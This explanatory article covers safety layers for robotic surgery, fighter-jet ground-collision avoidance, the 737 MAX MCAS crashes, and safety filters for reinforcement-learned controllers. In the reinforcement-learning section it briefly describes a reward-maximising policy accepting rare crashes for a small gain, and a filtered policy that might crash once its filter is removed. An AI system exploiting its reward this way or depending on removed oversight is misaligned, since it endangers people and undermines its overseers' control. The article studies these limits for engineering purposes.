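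Later trials of Mako also found better accuracy. Bell and colleagues compared 62 partial knee replacements done with Mako to 58 done conventionally and found that the Mako implants were closer to their planned positions. The largest trial is RACER-Knee, a British trial of total knee replacement published in August 2026, with 339 patients, 33 surgeons and 10 hospitals. Vaishya (2026) reports in *RACER-Knee Trial* that the leg's alignment missed the plan by an average of 2.0° with Mako and 2.8° without it. That 0.8° difference is about 1 mm across a shin bone 70 mm wide.

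Acrobot's advantage looks much larger, but the two trials used different operations and different measures. The surgeons in RACER-Knee chose their own alignment targets, as they would in ordinary practice. Conventional instruments may also have improved between the trials.

### Pain and function in the trials

Patients notice whether the knee hurts, bends and supports them on the stairs, but they don't directly feel a deviation from the plan. In the Acrobot trial, more accurate surgery tended to go with better function scores at six weeks and three months, but the groups were small.

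Henckel, Alsop and colleagues (2012) examined the 11 patients in each group who were still alive with their original implant seven years after surgery, in *Seven year follow up of a PRCT of robot assisted uni-compartmental knee*. The robot group averaged 183 out of 200 on a knee score, and the conventional group averaged 138. The comparison left out three knees in the conventional group whose implants surgeons had replaced because of pain, so it may understate the robot's advantage. However, the team included Acrobot's developers, and it compared two separate groups with a paired t-test, which is meant for matched pairs. With 11 patients in each group, a few low scores could also account for much of the gap.

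RACER-Knee had 168 patients in the Mako group and 171 in the conventional group. After a year, each patient completed the Forgotten Joint Score, which measures how unaware people are of their artificial joint in daily life. HealthDay's *Robotic arm assisted TKR offers similar outcome to conventional TKR* (2026) gives average scores of 49.2 with the robot and 50.2 without it. After adjustment, the conventional group scored 1.5 points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 7.5 points higher to 4.5 points lower. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 12 points, which the interval rules out. Pain and walking were also similar in the two groups.

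Patients did not know which operation they had received. Mako's bone markers need two extra 1 cm incisions, so surgeons made the same incisions in the conventional group, according to the University of Warwick's *RACER Information for Participants*. Patients who knew that a robot had helped might have expected a better knee and reported one.

The result was less favourable than some earlier evidence. *Robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty with MAKO is associated with improved functional outcomes* (Sodhi, Eaton-Brown and colleagues, 2025) had combined previous studies and found an advantage for Mako. Andrew Metcalfe and Edward Davis, who co-wrote that paper, also led RACER-Knee, so hostility to the robot is unlikely to explain the trial's disappointing result. Vaishya points out that many of the earlier studies were small, unmasked or observational.

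Robodoc, a robot that cuts the bone by itself, also improved accuracy more than function. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* (Netravali, Shen and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in which 30 patients had one knee done by Robodoc and the other by hand. Seven of the hand-cut knees and none of the robot-cut knees were at least 3° out of alignment, but the function scores were almost the same. In a trial with 100 patients, 12 knees in the manual group and none in the robot group were that far out of alignment, with no difference in function.

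One likely reason is that surgeons do not know the best alignment for each patient. Davis says they need to understand the ideal position better before they can benefit from the robot's precision. If the plan is wrong for a particular knee, following it more precisely will not help. Many knees may also tolerate an error of two or three degrees, and some pain has causes that no cut can correct.

RACER-Knee gives limited evidence about whether the boundary prevents injury. Sixteen patients in each group had a serious adverse event. This is reassuring about common complications, but if a saw cut an important ligament or artery in one operation in a thousand, a trial of this size would probably include no cases. The robot added 10.5 minutes and about £950 to an average operation, and it was not good value for the health service in the first year. Stryker paid the extra costs of the robotic operations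 but took no part in the analysis.

The researchers will follow the patients for ten years, which may show whether more accurate implants last longer. They are also running RACER-Hip, a hip replacement trial with the same main measure. The trial is due to run until 2033, according to the University of Warwick's *RACER-Hip*, which lists no results.

### A wall in the wrong place

A haptic boundary can work perfectly and still lead the surgeon to make the wrong cut. Suppose registration has rotated the boundary by 3°. Across 70 mm of bone, one edge of the cut is then 3.7 mm too high or too low relative to the other. The surgeon still feels a firm wall where the computer tells the motors to resist, and the robot records that the tool stayed inside the boundary throughout.

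Several ordinary mistakes can cause this. A CT scan shows bone clearly but cartilage poorly, so a probe that rests on 2 mm of cartilage marks a point 2 mm from the surface in the model. Someone may knock a marker after registration, which shifts the boundary even though the bone has not moved. The patient may also have moved during the scan and blurred it.

The software can check how closely the measured points fit the model, but the registration can be wrong even when the fit is close. If all the points lie on one fairly flat patch, the model can slide sideways along it and still fit. Spreading the points widely over the bone reduces this risk. The surgeon can also touch the probe to a landmark that the software did not use for the fit and see whether the screen shows the probe in the right place.

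There is little evidence on how often registration goes wrong. A review by Netravali and colleagues cites a surgeon who had no failures in his first 20 Mako operations and one failed registration of the shin bone in the next 17. He noticed the failure and finished the operation with conventional instruments. One case in 37 is compatible with a true rate from below one in a thousand to about one in seven. The same review reports that surgeons converted 5 of the first 100 Robodoc operations to manual surgery because of technical problems, but does not say how many of these conversions involved registration. Most of the review's authors worked for Robodoc's manufacturer.

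Somebody noticed each of these failures, and the surgeon served as the fallback controller, with a complete set of ordinary instruments and the skill to use them. An unnoticed registration error is more dangerous, and these reports do not include such cases. Scans after surgery can catch some of them, because they measure the leg without using the robot's registration. But the average error of 2.0° in RACER-Knee also includes the effects of imperfect cuts, the seating of the implant in its cement and measurement errors, so it does not show how often registration alone was wrong.

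The surgeon can still see the bone and may notice a cut that looks wrong. This protection is weakest in operations through small incisions, where the surgeon sees less and depends more on the boundary being in the right place. The Mako patent gives these operations as a main reason for using the robot.

### A learned policy on soft tissue

A fixed boundary works well for bone, which keeps its shape. Imperial College London's *Active constraints for robot-assisted neurosurgery* contrasts bone with soft tissue, which shifts and deforms when touched. A boundary drawn on an earlier scan of a gallbladder would no longer match the organ once an instrument pulled on it.

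Researchers have nevertheless begun to automate parts of soft-tissue surgery with learned policies. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on demonstrations of one step in gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the duct and artery that connect the organ to the body. The system has two neural networks. One takes the camera images and outputs the next task as a short instruction in words. The other turns the instruction and the images into movements. If an instrument is badly placed, the first network can output a correction, such as to move an arm to the left. People gave spoken corrections of this kind during development.

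In the main test, the robot completed the step on all eight pig gallbladders without human intervention. This is a considerable achievement for a sequence of 17 tasks on organs that differ in shape. But eight is a small sample, and a robot that failed in three operations out of ten would still succeed eight times in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The organs were also outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with a patient's breathing.

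The corrections helped the policy recover better from its own mistakes, but they are a different kind of protection from Mako's boundary because they came from a learned network that used images from the same robot's cameras. If blood on the lens hid the artery, both networks could be wrong at the same time. The eight successes show how well the policy performed, but not whether a separate layer would have stopped it from cutting the wrong duct.

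Such a layer would need a boundary that moves with the tissue. Souipas, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time active constraint generation and enforcement for surgical tools*, use a neural network to locate objects in three dimensions and generate the constraint during the procedure, so the boundary doesn't depend on an old scan. However, a detection error, like a registration error in knee surgery, makes the robot enforce the boundary in the wrong place.

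A more modest approach gives the robot a job in which mistakes do less harm. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested several learned policies as assistants that follow the suture thread while a surgeon handles the needle, and concluded that this kind of help is feasible. The robot could still pull too hard on the thread and tear tissue, but a cap on its pulling force would guard against that without any map of the patient's anatomy.

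## Fighter aircraft that take over to avoid the ground

A surgical robot that reaches its boundary resists the surgeon's hand but leaves the surgeon in charge of the tool. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) goes further and flies the aircraft itself for a few seconds. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at almost nine times the force of gravity (9 g). The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the student did not respond to a cockpit alarm to pull up or to three radio calls from the instructor. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its earlier rate of descent, the aircraft would have fallen 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds.

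Pilots also fly working aircraft into the ground when they are disoriented, distracted or mistaken about their height. Engineers call all of these crashes controlled flight into terrain. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 deaths, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's summary, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The laboratory developed Auto GCAS with NASA and the manufacturer over nearly three decades, and flight tests began in 2009, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The system contains no machine learning. It has a monitor that checks the human pilot's flying and a fallback controller that can take over. The pilot has the role that a learned task policy has in other machines.

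### How the recovery works

While the pilot flies, the computer keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. It compares this path with a stored digital map of the terrain ahead, adding a safety buffer. As long as the predicted recovery clears the buffered terrain, the pilot keeps full control, however steep the dive. When the recovery would no longer clear it, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It ends the manoeuvre as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground, and signals to the pilot that it has finished.

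The height that a recovery needs can be estimated from the speed v and the dive angle γ. During a pull-up at n g, the aircraft's path bends upwards at a rate of g(n − cos θ)/v, where θ is the remaining dive angle, while the aircraft descends at v sin θ. If the speed stays constant, adding up the descent until the aircraft is level gives a height loss of

Δh = (v²/g) ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)].

Suppose the aircraft flies at 250 m/s, or about 490 knots, and takes one second to roll upright before it pulls up at 5 g. In a 45° dive, it loses 177 m during the roll and 450 m during the pull-up, so the recovery must start at least 627 m above flat ground. The right-hand column of the table adds 1.5 seconds of descent, for a reason explained below.

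| Dive angle | Height lost in the recovery | Height 1.5 s before the last moment |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 119 m | 216 m |
| 30° | 335 m | 522 m |
| 45° | 627 m | 892 m |
| 60° | 967 m | 1,292 m |

The height lost in the pull-up grows with the square of the speed, so a fixed minimum altitude would be too low for a fast, steep dive and needlessly high for a shallow one. The prediction also has to match what the aircraft can do. If the aircraft in the 45° dive managed only 4 g, it would need another 143 m of height. The buffer has to cover such errors as well as errors in the map.

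### Why the system acts so late

Auto GCAS had three groups of requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance, even though it put collision avoidance last.

The requirements about harm keep the recovery from causing an accident. It must not start during aerial refuelling, when another aircraft is a few metres away. It also must not start when the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is too high, because a hard pull could make the aircraft uncontrollable. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or start one by hand. If a subsystem that supports Auto GCAS fails, the automatic recovery must stay off, because a faulty navigation unit, for example, could make the computer roll the aircraft upside down and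 pull it into the ground.

To avoid interfering, the system must not activate during landings and must let the pilot switch it off. The engineers also needed to know how late a recovery had to start for pilots not to regard it as a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated the timing and their own anxiety. For each recovery, the engineers measured how much longer the pilot could have waited before the aircraft would scrape the ground. From the results, they chose 1.5 seconds as the limit. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than that remaining counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

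In the 45° dive above, a recovery would therefore have to begin below 892 m to avoid being a nuisance and above 627 m to work. The aircraft falls through that range in 1.5 seconds. Starting earlier would give more protection against errors in the map or the prediction, but it would interrupt pilots who had the dive under control. One pilot in a study of the system's introduction thought that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off.

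Pilots can also choose between a normal mode and one with smaller buffers for low flying. The recovery manoeuvre helped win their trust because it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, as pilots are trained to do. An optimised manoeuvre might lose less height but surprise the pilot.

### Aircraft saved, and the limits of the system

AFRL's latest official count is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, up from 10 aircraft and 11 pilots in an earlier count. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) cites a forecast that the system would save 11 F-16s and nine pilots over the fleet's remaining life. The official count has already reached the forecast number of aircraft and passed the forecast number of pilots.

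Counting a recovery as a save depends partly on judging what would have happened without the system. That is easy when the pilot was unconscious, as in 2016, but harder when the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a moment later. Measuring how much the system reduces the risk would also require the hours flown and the number of crashes among aircraft that have it. Still, at least some of these pilots would almost certainly have died without it. After the 2016 recovery, the student and the instructor visited the test squadron at Edwards Air Force Base and met in an auditorium named after Aaron George, a test pilot who died with the photographer Judson Brohmer when their jet hit the ground in 2001. The squadron's commander told the U.S. Air Force that the system, which their jet did not have, could have saved them.

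AFRL also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. With such crashes put at 75 per cent of all F-16 deaths, that would be nearly three-quarters of the total, provided that every aircraft had the system and every pilot left it on. Auto GCAS cannot help an aircraft that is too slow to pull up or already out of control. It compares the aircraft's path only with the ground, so avoiding other aircraft requires a separate system, Auto ACAS, which chooses among nine manoeuvres. False alarms remain a concern, and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* proposes a different controller to reduce them.

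### From one aircraft to a general method

Auto GCAS is a form of run-time assurance, and the same approach could supervise a neural network instead of a pilot. Such supervision is useful because testing alone can rarely show that a complex controller is safe enough. The standard in commercial aviation is no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It would take 10,000 aircraft flying day and night more than eleven years to fly that many hours, and an update to the controller could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

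For a simple machine, engineers can calculate in advance all the states a monitor should treat as safe. A fighter has too many combinations of speed, height, attitude and surroundings for this, so Auto GCAS instead simulates the recovery from the aircraft's current state. This method also works over changing terrain, although the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

Hobbs and colleagues also distinguish latched takeovers, which last until a set condition is met, from unlatched ones, which end as soon as the monitor's alarm clears. Auto GCAS is temporarily latched and holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground. An unlatched version could end the manoeuvre halfway through the pull-up. If the pilot was still unconscious, the nose might drop again and trigger another recovery closer to the ground. Even a temporary latch may be too short for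 a learned controller that has malfunctioned, because the fault will remain after the danger has passed. In that case, the fallback can stay in control until a person has reset the computer, or it can complete the flight itself.

Monitors can also conflict. A pull-up that avoids a hill might send the aircraft into another aircraft above it, so engineers have combined the systems for avoiding ground and mid-air collisions into one that accounts for both dangers before choosing a manoeuvre.

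Run-time assurance is unsuitable when there is no safe action to fall back on, and unnecessary when a controller failure would endanger neither people nor the mission. Hobbs and colleagues intend it to add confidence in a controller that there is already some reason to trust, so it does not justify using a poor one.

### What the F3269 practice adds

The standards body ASTM International has turned this method into requirements, mainly for unmanned aircraft. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269) was first published in 2017 and revised in 2021. Aviation authorities normally want evidence of how each piece of software was developed and checked, which a neural network or a computer bought from the car industry may lack. F3269 lets a designer use such a component anyway, provided that the parts around it meet the usual requirements.

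Those parts include the monitor, the switch, the fallback controller (which F3269 calls the recovery function) and an input manager, which checks data before the other parts use them. Among other things, the input manager tests whether independent measurements agree with each other and with how aircraft move. For example, if the speed and flight path angle indicate a climb, the measured altitude should be rising.

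In the paper *ASTM F3269*, written while the second edition was in preparation, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain that the monitor and the recovery function need the same level of assurance that the unverified controller's job demands. If that job is flight-critical and needs level A, the strictest, the monitor and recovery function need level A too, so a monitor with less assurance cannot make an unproven autopilot acceptable.

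The other rule is that at every point where the unverified controller may operate, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery that can keep the aircraft safe. Suppose a company wants to fly a drone between 20 and 120 m above the ground, and its only recovery is a parachute that needs 40 m to open. The company would have to keep the drone above 40 m or add another recovery for lower flight.

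F3269 also makes it easier to update the unverified controller after the first approval. But it is not an approval in itself, and when ASTM wrote it, there was no accepted official guidance for certifying commercial drones with such controllers. It does not cover how the hardware and software fit together, so designers have to address that separately.

### Learned agents in a real fighter

The US Air Force has tested learned controllers, which their developers call agents, in the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 also called VISTA. In December 2022, developers loaded several agents into the aircraft and flew it over several days. The agents came from Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and had previously fought only simulated dogfights. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the flights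 showed that such agents could control a full-size fighter.

Less than a year after the agents were first installed on the aircraft, one flew a dogfight against a human pilot. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. In some tests, engineers switched sets of algorithms in minutes. This pace is useful for research, but it means the 21 flights did not all test the same controller.

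The aircraft always flies with a safety pilot, who can take over from the agent. FlightGlobal reports that the two safety pilots in the dogfight trials never had to intervene. When Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the aircraft in May 2024, neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. These are good results for a new technology, but even if all 21 flights passed without an intervention, the true intervention rate could be as high as about 13 per cent of flights, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The safety pilots were also experts watching for trouble, and most supervisors could not sustain such demanding work every day.

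In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an agent trained in simulation had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres in the X-62A (Army Recognition, *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI*). Two more test programmes followed in April. In one, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer its aircraft towards another. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights during one of the Air Force's latest experiments.

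The other April programme included safety rules to stop an autonomous agent from exceeding operational limits set by its users. These rules are the part closest to Auto GCAS, but Kohler's Air Force article, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, does not give the limits or report how often the rules were triggered. The best public evidence on limits enforced in this aircraft comes from an earlier experiment with a human at the controls.

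### A filter that shares control with the pilot

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a safety filter on the X-62A during five flights in September 2024. As the aircraft nears a limit, their system, Guardrails, gradually mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn away from the boundary. Guardrails enforced a minimum and maximum altitude, a geofence (a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross) and a range of 0.2 to 4 g. Pilots tried to break these limits, in one test for ten minutes.

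Such limits affect each other. A level turn at a bank angle φ requires 1/cos φ g, so a 60° bank takes 2 g and a 75° bank takes 3.9 g, just inside the limit. At 200 m/s, the turn radius is about 2.4 km at 60° and 1.1 km at 75°. An aircraft flying straight at the geofence must therefore begin to turn at least 1.1 km away, and earlier in practice because it takes time to bank. A filter that checked the boundary and the g limit separately might let the aircraft get so close that it would have to either cross the geofence or exceed the g limit.

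Guardrails kept the aircraft inside the altitude limits and the geofence in all 14 test runs. The measured g force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The filter had capped the commanded force, but its simplified model of the aircraft did not predict that the real force would overshoot the command. A lower cap or a better model could remove this error. The aircraft also lost a lot of speed in some manoeuvres, and none of the enforced limits addressed this.

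When the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control moved back and forth. A stronger filter would reduce this motion but leave the pilot with less control near the limit. Guardrails also intervened quite far from the floor. Auto GCAS avoids this early interference by waiting, but then has to take over abruptly. That suits a danger pilots rarely approach by choice, but a gradual filter is better for an aircraft that has to fly along a boundary for some time.

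The tests did not show how Guardrails would perform with a learned agent flying the aircraft, although its mathematics allows for one. Such an agent could find combinations of commands that the test pilots never tried. Singletary runs a company that sells this kind of safety technology, so an independent trial with a learned agent would be valuable.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an automatic safety layer can become dangerous. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the measured angle of attack was too high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

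MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21° too high. Indonesia's transport safety committee traced the error to an earlier repair in its final report of October 2019. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain repeatedly trimmed it back up. He then handed control to the first officer, who countered MCAS less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

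On 10 March 2019, the same function pushed down the nose of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report gives readings of about 75° from the left sensor and 15° from the right. A wing cannot meet the air at both angles, so comparing the readings would have exposed the fault at once. The Ethiopian and American investigators later disagreed about why the sensor had failed and how much the crew's actions mattered, but both found that the false reading had triggered MCAS.

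Auto GCAS has far more power over its aircraft than MCAS had in a single activation, but it performs one short recovery and returns control to the pilot when the ground is no longer in the way. MCAS could move the tail by up to 2.5° in about nine seconds, four times the roughly 0.6° in Boeing's original design. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still read too high, MCAS could act again five seconds later, any number of times, so the limit on each activation did not limit their combined effect.

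The pilots could override MCAS with two switches that cut the electric power to the tail's trim motor. Another crew had used them the evening before the Lion Air crash, when the same aircraft had the same fault. But MCAS was not in the flight manuals, and that crew left the switches out of their fault report. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column, a natural reaction, also stopped the automatic trim from pushing the nose down. MCAS disabled that protection while it was active.

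The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumptions about pilots in a September 2019 report. Boeing had used a simulator to test how crews would respond if the tail moved by itself, but it had not simulated the faulty sensor, which also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree. The pilots had to find the cause amid these alarms while the nose kept dropping. The Ethiopian crew did use the cut-off switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail with the hand wheel. Judging by the flight data, they restored the electric power, and MCAS then acted one last time.

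Before the 737 MAX returned to service, the US Federal Aviation Administration required changes to each of these features in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5°. It can act only once each time the angle rises too high, and it can never move the tail further than the pilots can counter with the control column. Pilots must also train in a simulator for an MCAS failure. With only two sensors, the computer still cannot identify the faulty one, so a single fault leaves the aircraft without MCAS for the rest of the flight. This is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. An unstable aircraft that depended on its safety layer would need a third sensor or some other way to identify the faulty one.

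## A reinforcement-learned controller inside a safety filter

Unlike the pilots who tested Guardrails, who could already fly, a controller that learns by reinforcement begins with more or less random actions. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. The goal is to maximize the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

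Engineers can discourage dangerous behaviour by subtracting a penalty from the reward. Suppose a delivery cart loses 100 points whenever it hits a wall. A shortcut earns it an extra 0.2 points per trip but causes a crash once in 1,000 trips, an average loss of 0.1 points per trip. The policy with the highest expected total therefore takes the shortcut. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the average loss would exceed the gain, but a shortcut with the same gain that caused a crash only once in 10,000 trips would still raise the expected total.

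Other algorithms set a budget for the expected cost of violations. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects that a limit on an average still allows rare catastrophes in individual runs. With either penalties or budgets, the policy also has to cause some crashes before training can make them less likely, which is expensive on a real robot.

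A safety filter checks each action before it reaches the motors, so it can prevent crashes during and after training. Many filters use control barrier functions or reachability analysis.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it. For a cart whose motor can produce any commanded speed at once, h can simply be the distance to the wall. The filter limits how quickly h may fall:

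ḣ ≥ −αh.

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the wall, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, so does its permitted rate of fall.

To see why this keeps the cart safe, multiply h by e^(αt). The product changes at the rate (ḣ + αh)e^(αt), which the condition keeps at zero or above, so the product never decreases. It follows that

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt),

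and the right-hand side never reaches zero.

Many commands may meet the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the task policy's request. It finds the command u that minimises

(u − u_task)², subject to ḣ ≥ −αh.

The cart's distance to the wall, h, shrinks at the cart's speed u, so ḣ = −u and the condition becomes u ≤ αh. Suppose the cart is 0.3 m from the wall, α is 2 per second and the policy outputs a speed of 1.0 m/s. The highest permitted speed is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m/s, so the filter sends 0.6 m/s to the motor. An output of 0.4 m/s would pass unchanged. If the policy keeps outputting 1.0 m/s, the cart slows down as it approaches the wall. It is 0.11 m away after half a second and 0.04 m away after a second.

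On an open floor, the filter keeps the harmless part of a command. If the policy outputs 1.0 m/s towards the wall and 0.5 m/s along it, the filter reduces only the speed towards the wall.

Real brakes complicate this. A cart that follows the limit exactly has to slow down at a rate of α²h. At 0.3 m, that is 1.2 m/s², which brakes capable of 2 m/s² can manage. At 1 m, where the filter permits 2 m/s, it is 4 m/s², which they cannot. For a cart with these brakes, distance alone is therefore not a valid barrier function at higher speeds. The function has to include the speed, as the formula for the cart's safe set does:

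h = 4d − v².

If a is the acceleration towards the wall, then ḣ = −4v − 2va, and the condition becomes

a ≤ α(4d − v²)/(2v) − 2.

At 1 m and 1.5 m/s, with α = 2, the filter requires the cart to brake at 0.83 m/s² or more. With α = 10, it would let the cart accelerate at up to 3.8 m/s², and the cart would brake later and harder. At the edge of the safe set, the formula requires full braking for any α.

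For most machines, choosing the nearest command is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, note that solving it can still be too slow at very high control rates, and they derive a direct formula for the answer. Finding a valid barrier function is often harder. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in their review of the field, *The Safety Filter*, report that existing methods tend to work only for restricted types of machine and struggle with complex robots.

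### Reachability filters

A reachability filter relies on a value function, V. This gives the smallest safety margin that the robot would ever have if it did its best to stay safe from now on. For the cart, the margin is the distance to the wall and the best action is full braking, so

V = d − v²/4.

When the cart is 1 m from the wall and moving at 1.5 m/s, V is 0.44 m. V is negative when the cart is moving too fast to stop in time.

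Few machines have such a simple formula. For the others, a computer finds V by repeating the calculation

V(x) = min{g(x), max_u min_w V(next state)}.

Here g(x) is the present margin in state x, u is the robot's action and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, within limits that the designer sets. The value V of a state is the smaller of its present margin and the best margin the robot can secure from the next state under the worst disturbance. The computer starts with V equal to g everywhere and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. This also produces the fallback controller, which in each state takes the action that leads to the highest V.

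The filter passes the task policy's action if V will still be at least zero in the next state, even with the worst disturbance. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback. It therefore restricts the policy as little as possible and intervenes only at the last moment. At 0.3 m from the wall, it allows the requested 1.0 m/s because the cart needs only 0.25 m to stop. It brakes fully 0.05 s later.

| Distance to the wall | Highest speed, barrier filter with h = d and α = 2 | Highest speed, reachability filter |
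|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.00 m/s | 1.41 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.60 m/s | 1.10 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.63 m/s |
| 0.05 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.45 m/s |

The barrier filter is more conservative than the reachability filter, so the cart approaches the wall more slowly. A cart moving at 1 m/s when it is 50 cm from the wall takes 1.15 s to get within 5 cm with the barrier filter, and 0.53 s with the reachability filter.

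The barrier filter's caution also protects against errors in the model of the machine, which both filters depend on. Suppose a wet floor halves the cart's braking to 1 m/s². The reachability filter still lets the cart travel at 1 m/s until it is 0.25 m from the wall, so it hits the wall at 0.71 m/s. The barrier filter starts slowing the cart 0.5 m from the wall, so it stops just as it reaches the wall.

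Reachability analysis needs far more computation. With 100 grid points per variable, the cart's two variables, distance and speed, require 10,000 points, while six variables require a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. A humanoid with 19 joints has at least 38, a position and a speed for each joint. Engineers can train a neural network to approximate V for such a machine, but the network makes errors, so safety is no longer guaranteed. They can also simulate the fallback from the current state, as Auto GCAS does in the F-16.

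A single filter can also combine the two methods, because a smooth enough value function is itself a valid barrier function. Hsu and colleagues point out that such a filter can intervene gradually without giving up any of the largest possible safe set.

### Whether a filter costs performance

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that a safety filter need not make a policy worse at its task, although many researchers have reported or assumed that it does, since it overrules some actions and interferes with learning. They pass every action through the filter during training and then deploy the policy with the same filter. As training improves, the filtered policy's performance approaches that of the best policy that never causes a failure.

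The theorem requires a perfect filter, which always produces a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. An action counts as safe if the machine is certain to remain in the largest possible safe set afterwards. With such a filter, the machine stays safe throughout training, even while the policy is poor. An algorithm that would find the best policy without a filter can also find the best policy with this one.

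The proof treats the filter as part of the policy's environment. Suppose the cart can stand still or drive at 0.5 or 1.0 m/s, and only 1.0 m/s is unsafe at its current position. The best safe policy chooses between standing still and 0.5 m/s. A policy behind a perfect filter can propose all three actions, but the filter replaces 1.0 m/s with one of the two safe ones. The cart has the same two options either way, so the best achievable result is the same.

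The Bellman equation extends this argument from one action to the whole future. If J(s) is the highest expected total reward from state s, then

J(s) = max over actions of [reward + γ × expected J(next state)],

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the best safe policy, the maximum runs over the safe actions. For the filtered policy, it runs over every proposal after the filter has dealt with it, which gives exactly the same actions. Both problems therefore have the same equation.

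The equation also has only one solution. If the largest difference between two solutions is D, applying the right-hand side to both gives functions that differ by at most γD. Applying it leaves solutions unchanged, so D is at most γD and must be zero. The best filtered policy therefore scores the same as the best safe policy. If training stops within 2 points of the best filtered score, the deployed policy with its filter is also within 2 points of the best safe score.

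The proof assumes that the filter is perfect and unchanging, that the machine starts inside the safe set, that its environment and rewards follow fixed rules, and that rewards have upper and lower limits. It also requires some technical conditions, such as that the safe set includes its boundary. The training algorithm's own requirements, such as trying enough different actions, must still hold with the filter in place.

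The theorem compares the trained policy with the best safe policy, so a policy that is free to crash might still earn more reward. It gives no estimate of how long training takes, and it holds only if the filter stays on after training. If the filter turns 1.0 m/s into 0.5 m/s, proposing either speed earns the same reward, so training doesn't favor the safe proposal. If someone later switches the filter off, the policy might drive the robot into the wall at full speed.

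### Experiments with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested their method on a small simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a public set of test tasks. In one task, the car drove to a goal without touching any of four pillars or crossing a surrounding wall. In the other, it followed a circle as fast as possible, again inside a wall. The car had 72 sensor readings in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many to compute the value function and the fallback on a grid, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate both.

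They built two filters from these networks. The value filter accepted an action if the learned value function rated it safe. The simulation filter predicted what would happen if the car took the action and then followed the fallback for up to 100 steps. It accepted the action only if the car could slow almost to a stop without a violation.

The simulation filter prevented every violation in five training runs on each task. The value filter allowed some violations, but not as many as two methods without a filter, one that ended the attempt after each violation and one that used a violation budget. The filtered policies' final scores were at least as high as those of the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the policy with the simulation filter learned fastest and scored highest, possibly because it wasted fewer attempts on crashes.

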